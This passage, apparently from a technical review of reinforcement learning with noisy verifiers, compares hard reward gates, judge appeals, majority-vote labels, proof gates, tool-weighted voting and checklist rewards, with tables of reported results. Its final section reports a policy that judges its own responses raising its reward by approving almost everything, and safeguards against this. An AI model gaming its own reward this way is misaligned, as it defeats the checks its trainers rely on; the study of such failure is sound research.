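where $v_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. They warn that the reward becomes exponentially rarer as criteria accumulate, and they did not train a model with it.

If the policy meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all ten 11% of the time, and 40% of groups of eight contain no success. At 70% per criterion, the success rate falls to 2.8%, and 80% of groups contain no success. Real criteria often succeed or fail together, which makes the problem less severe, but a group in which every response meets only nine of the ten criteria still gives no signal.

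Checking errors also accumulate across criteria. With ten criteria and independent errors, a checker that wrongly fails each satisfied criterion 2% of the time gives no reward to 18% of perfect responses. At a 5% error rate, this rises to 40%. Adding criteria doesn't protect against false positives to the same degree. A response that violates five criteria is rewarded only if the checker misses all five violations, but one that violates a single criterion can be rewarded after one mistake, however many other criteria there are.

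As a compromise, Yu and colleagues mark some criteria as essential and set the reward to zero if a response fails one of them or only partly satisfies two. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum over all criteria, so responses that pass the gate can still receive different rewards. Their tasks have about three criteria each, which keeps the gate from zeroing the reward too often.

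## Experiments comparing hard gates with soft weights

A fair comparison of a hard gate with a soft weight gives both the same second opinions and changes only how training uses them. Few experiments do this, and the closest come from work on appeals and on training without answer keys.

### One stream of appeals, two uses

Cai and colleagues trained four models on math problems with a rule-based checker and sent a random tenth of the answers it rejected to TinyV, a small judge model. In one version, TinyV's verdict replaced the checker's. In another, they used TinyV's verdicts to estimate the checker's false negative rate, which set the weights of the forward correction. The table gives average accuracy over six math benchmarks, in percent.

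| Model | Untrained | Rule alone | Judge alone | Appeals | Appeals with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Overturning rejections did worse than the rule alone on three of the four models, while the correction beat the rule by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four. When a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, the correction beat the rule by 2.9 and 1.3 points on two models and trailed it by 0.2 and 0.9 on the other two.

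The poor result for appeals seems to conflict with the gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points that Xu and colleagues got from the same judge. The main difference is that Xu and colleagues appealed every rejection. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues appealed 8.1% of rollouts and TinyV overturned 23% of those, so appeals changed only about 1.9% of all rewards. Appealing a tenth of the rejections is enough to estimate an error rate, but it leaves mistakes in the other rejections uncorrected.

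Partial appeals also give identical answers different rewards. If all eight rollouts give the same correct answer in a form that the rules reject, appealing all of them would reward all eight, and the advantages would be zero. If only one is appealed and accepted, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The final benchmarks may also have favored the rule, because the same kind of rule-based checker graded them, and a policy trained on that checker alone is more likely to learn the formats it accepts. Even so, changing 2% of rewards seems too little to cause a 1.5-point loss, and part of the loss may be due to chance.

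Judge quality cannot explain the gap between the last two columns, since both versions used TinyV on the same kind of sample. But the corrected version also skipped GRPO's centering and standardization, and no run tested that change alone. The paper is also inconsistent about how the corrected version used appeals. One appendix says they both estimated the rate and overturned rejections, and another says they only estimated the rate.

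The published statistics also raise doubts about the mechanism. They suggest that the correction may have worked partly because its estimate of the false negative rate was too high. The corrected version sent 9.3% of rollouts to TinyV on appeal. If that was a tenth of the rejections, the rules rejected about 93% of rollouts and accepted 7%. TinyV overturned 27% of the appeals, which implies an estimated false negative rate of almost 0.8, far above what most audits of math checkers have found. The correction's fixed baseline would then be about 0.2, whereas a false negative rate of 10% would put it at 0.9. The lower baseline is much closer to the actual acceptance rate, so the updates would have had less variance.

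A second comparison, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supports the same conclusion. One run used a stronger checker, the Math-Verify library, on every response and averaged 30.7%. Another used it only on a sample of rejected responses, together with the correction, and averaged 33.5%. Since the second run made fewer checks, its higher score suggests that the gain came from the changed update and not from catching more errors.

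The judge did worst when it supplied the whole reward, leaving Llama below its starting point. An appendix helps explain this. The MATH-500 error rates quoted earlier, 33.6% false positives for the judge and 10.4% false negatives for the rule, are shares of all 500 responses. They would be higher as shares of the wrong and correct responses respectively, so the earlier calculations with them are only illustrative. If the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored its usual 52%, only about 188 of its responses were really wrong, and the judge accepted 168 of them, including one that just repeated an empty answer box.

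### When the majority answer is the label

Some training problems have no reference answer. One substitute is to sample many rollouts, take the most common final answer $\hat a$ as the label, and reward every rollout that gives it:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $i$. The reward contains no outside information about correctness. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning when it is applied to the unlabeled test problems.

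Suppose eight rollouts answer 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 18, 20 and 24, and the correct answer is 15. Each rollout that answers 12 gets an advantage of +1.29, and each of the other five, including the two correct ones, gets −0.77. On this prompt the reward rejects every correct response and accepts half of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.5 and training makes the correct answer less likely.

Even with a wrong label, some of the rewards are right. The rollouts with 18, 20 and 24 are incorrect, so their zero rewards are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong majority. This protection weakens as the policy concentrates on its most frequent answers. In another run they cite, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward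 kept rising.

Majority labels can still work well for a while. Training with them on AIME 2024 problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on those problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. With larger training sets, every self-generated reward that one study examined eventually led to collapse, usually by about 1,000 steps.

### A proof gate on the majority answer

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, reward the majority answer only if a system can prove it in Lean. Each group needs one attempt at a proof, however many different answers it contains. The reward is

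$$r_i = \delta\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a] + (1-\delta)\,f_i$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the proof succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true, and $f_i$ is a fallback reward for groups without a proof.

The simplest fallback gives every rollout zero, so the group teaches the policy nothing. Their own fallback, ResZero, sets the majority answer aside and ranks the remaining rollouts by how many of the others agree with them. If the majority has a share $\alpha$ of the group, a rollout outside it receives

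$$f_i = \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) + c\,\alpha^2$$

where $z_i$ is the share of the other remaining rollouts that give the same answer, $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$, and $c = 0.01$. A rollout in the majority receives $-c\alpha + c\alpha^2$. In the example with eight rollouts, the advantages are:

| Reward | Answer 12 (three rollouts) | Answer 15, correct (two rollouts) | 18, 20 and 24 (one each) |
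|---|---|---|---|
| True label | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Majority answer | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Proof gate, zero otherwise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof gate, ResZero otherwise | −0.06 | +1.59 | −0.99 |

ResZero barely penalizes the majority here. It mainly promotes the runner-up, which happens to be correct. Chen and colleagues intend the signal to grow with the size of the majority, but every term contains a factor of $\alpha$, which GRPO's standardization cancels.

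The same rule does harm when the majority is right but the proof attempt fails. If six rollouts give the correct answer and two share the same wrong one, a failed proof gives the wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answer −0.58. How often this happens depends on the gate's coverage of correct answers.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The gated runs used the same data and proof system and differed only in the fallback. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, including tests of programming and general knowledge.

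| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority answer | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Proof gate, zero otherwise | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof gate, random answer otherwise | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof gate, majority answer otherwise | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof gate, ResZero otherwise | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

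With ResZero, the gate matched training on true labels. The match was looser on the five math tests alone, where the gated runs averaged 0.4 and 0.9 points above true labels for the two smaller models and 1.5 points below for the largest. When a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, the gated policies scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than those trained on true labels. ResZero promotes less common answers, which may have kept the policy's answers more varied.

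The second-to-last row shows how uncertain these numbers are. If the fallback also rewards the majority answer, the reward is the same whether or not the proof succeeds, so this method should be identical to plain majority voting. Yet it scored 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to reinforcing answers after verification has failed, but under the formula those answers get the same reward as in plain majority voting. The runs may have collapsed at different times, or the software may have differed in ways the paper doesn't describe. Either would make differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table hard to interpret.

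The Lean system mentioned earlier, with a precision of 84.5%, accepted 88.0% of the correct answers on Chen and colleagues' training problems. The model judge had a precision of 75.9% and accepted 96.1%. Higher precision alone did not give a clear advantage: the gate with a zero fallback beat the judge by 1.6 points on one model and trailed slightly on the other two. Replacing the zeros with ResZero added 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points. The gate's precision kept many wrong majorities from earning a reward, but matching the performance of true labels also required a useful signal in the groups it could not certify.

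### Weighting votes by a tool's verdict

A check can also influence the choice of label without a power of veto. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model translate each rollout's calculations into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as verified. Verified rollouts get $\omega$ votes each and the others keep one, so the label becomes

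$$\tilde a = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{if verified} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then rewards every rollout that gives $\tilde a$, verified or not.

They trained five models separately on the problems from each of three math benchmarks, sampling 64 responses per problem to choose the label. The table compares scores on those same problems, in percent.

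| Model | AIME 2024, majority / weighted | AMC, majority / weighted | MATH-500, majority / weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 / 20.8 | 48.9 / 50.9 | 73.0 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 / 4.1 | 28.6 / 30.7 | 63.2 / 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 / 40.0 | 71.7 / 74.2 | 88.4 / 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 / 8.3 | 16.9 / 19.9 | 40.0 / 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 / 17.1 | 31.3 / 34.2 | 61.6 / 63.3 |

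Weighted voting did better in all 15 cases, which is unlikely to be luck, even though many of the individual gains are no larger than the variation between evaluations. A consistent difference in set-up is harder to rule out, because Liao and colleagues took some of the majority-vote scores from the original study of that method.

The gains were also larger on harder problems, where the majority answer is wrong more often. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 0.2 points on the two easiest levels and 2.0 to 2.3 points on the three hardest. Gupta and Joshi report that the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME problems.

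According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the rollouts that the tool verified were actually correct, and using the same verifier as a hard filter hurt performance. Such low precision would make a poor gate, but a weighted vote needs only to verify correct rollouts more often than wrong ones. Consider two invented problems, each with 64 rollouts, where verified rollouts get five votes:

| | Problem 1, correct answer | Problem 1, leading mistake | Problem 2, correct answer | Problem 2, leading mistake |
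|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 12 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Verified rollouts | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Votes with weighting | 48 | 44 | 40 | 18 |

Problem 1 is hard, and the majority answer is wrong. If the tool also verifies 10 of the remaining 32 rollouts, which give scattered wrong answers, its precision is only 9 out of 25, or 36%, but the weighted vote still finds the correct answer. Problem 2 is easy to solve but hard to turn into a program, as a geometry problem might be. The filter keeps only two rollouts, both wrong, and picks their answer, while the weighted vote picks the correct answer, which a large majority of rollouts give.

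The filter and the weights use the same verdicts, so precision cannot explain why one hurts and the other helps. The results differ because the filter discards every rollout that the tool fails to verify, although many may be correct. The Lean gate could be stricter because it recognized 88% of correct answers, but a fallback still improved its results.

### Buying a few true labels

Majority voting can also work alongside a limited number of true labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, estimate how reliable each problem's majority answer is and obtain true labels where they expect a correction to help most. The policy trains on the majority answer for the remaining problems. Gupta and Joshi report that labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected the problems, but not when they were selected at random.

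Both versions obtained the same number of labels, of the same quality, so the difference comes from how often a label replaces a wrong one. Suppose the majority vote is wrong on 26% of problems. Correctly labeling a random fifth of all problems would reduce the share of wrong labels to 21%, while using the same number of labels only where the vote is wrong would reduce it to 6%.

Wang and colleagues' method must choose where to request labels before seeing them, so it cannot target them perfectly. If nearly every rollout makes the same mistake, the answer can look reliable, and a rule that requests labels only where rollouts disagree would miss the mistake.

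Targeting suits this use of labels but would bias the audit correction of Moya and colleagues, which relies on a random sample.

### Partial credit from a checklist

A hard gate gives no credit to a response that meets only some of the requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a soft reward for prompts with several requirements, such as writing three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". A language model turns each prompt into a checklist, and the reward is the fraction of items that a judge marks as met.

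They measured two judges on responses from the untrained policy, using exact rules as the reference:

| Judge and task | Correct cases accepted | Wrong cases rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, whole response | 47.7% | 66.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, single item | 87.3% | 71.7% | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, whole response | 55.2% | 70.9% | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, single item | 86.0% | 71.2% | 0.57 |

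Both judges were much better at checking one requirement than at judging the whole response at once. Splitting up the question produces this benefit, even without partial credit. If the smaller judge checks three items with independent errors, and a response must pass all three, this hard gate accepts 67% of fully correct responses and 22% of those that miss one requirement. Its $J$ on these near misses is 0.45, about three times the judge's overall $J$ for whole responses.

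A graded score helps most when no response succeeds completely. Under the same assumptions, a response that meets two of three requirements gets an average graded score of 0.68, and one that meets only one gets 0.48. The hard gate accepts them 22% and 7% of the time. Relative to the noise, the graded score separates these two responses about twice as well as the hard gate does. The two rewards are about equally good at separating a complete success from a near miss.

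The drawback is that partial credit changes the goal. Dash and colleagues prove conditions under which the checklist's average verdict gives an update closer to the ideal one than a single verdict on the whole response. For a fully correct response, it is enough that the judge accepts a satisfied item at least as often as it accepts a correct response as a whole. For a response that fails, the condition is

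$$\left(1 - q' + J'\Delta\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

where $q$ is the share of wrong responses that the judge rejects, $q'$ is the share of unmet items that it rejects, $J'$ is its Youden index for single items, $\Delta$ is the fraction of items that the response meets, and $K$ is the number of items. With the smaller judge and three items, the condition holds when the response meets one requirement but not when it meets two. Partial credit is therefore riskiest for near misses, which earn almost as much as a success. The proof also assumes independent errors across items, and shared errors would reduce the benefit of averaging.

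In training, checklist rewards raised the score of Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval from 73.9% to 84.2% with the smaller judge and 85.0% with the larger one. Training on exact rules reached 88.9%. A separate set of shorter runs varied the checklist and the judge independently:

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
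|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true list of requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Exact rules reached 87.2% in runs of the same length. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, errors in the checklist thus lowered the score by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the judge's remaining errors lowered it by another 0.6 to 1.3. A more precise judge cannot make up for requirements missing from the checklist. The judge's quality still mattered, since using the untrained policy as the judge with the same checklists gave no improvement over the starting score.

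### When the policy is its own judge

Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own responses while it trained. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. With a separate, fixed judge, the policy can raise its reward only by changing its responses. When the policy and judge share weights, the model can also raise its reward by approving more items, and can end up approving almost everything.

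Their method, Soft-SVeRL, adds three safeguards:

- The model judges each item several times, and an item passes only if at least 75% of the verdicts are positive.
- The model also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses where the repeated verdicts mostly agree.
- A penalty discourages positive verdicts on items that received at least one, in responses that did not pass the whole checklist.

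The reward also combines a hard and a soft part. A response that passes every item receives 1, and any other receives the fraction of items it passed, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ gives less credit for partial success, which brings the reward closer to a strict gate.

After 100 steps, the versions with safeguards scored as follows:

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Known labels, three verdicts per item, strong penalty | 74.8% |
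| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 76.3% |
| Eight verdicts per item instead of three | 77.0% |

The strong penalty probably suppressed some deserved approvals along with the false ones. The last step is harder to interpret because changing the number of verdicts also changes the strictness of the gate. A 75% threshold requires three positive verdicts out of three, but only six out of eight. An item that the model approves 80% of the time would pass the gate 51% of the time with three verdicts and 80% of the time with eight. The gain of 0.7 points could therefore come from wider coverage as well as from less noise.

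Of these safeguards, only the known labels provide outside information about correctness. The other two reuse the model's own verdicts, so they can make the judge more consistent or stricter but cannot reveal an error that it makes every time. All four versions trained on known labels, so their scores do not show how well the other two safeguards would work alone. The best version gained about 3 points in 100 steps, compared with 8.5 to 10 points in 200 steps for separate judges using DeepSeek-R1's checklists.
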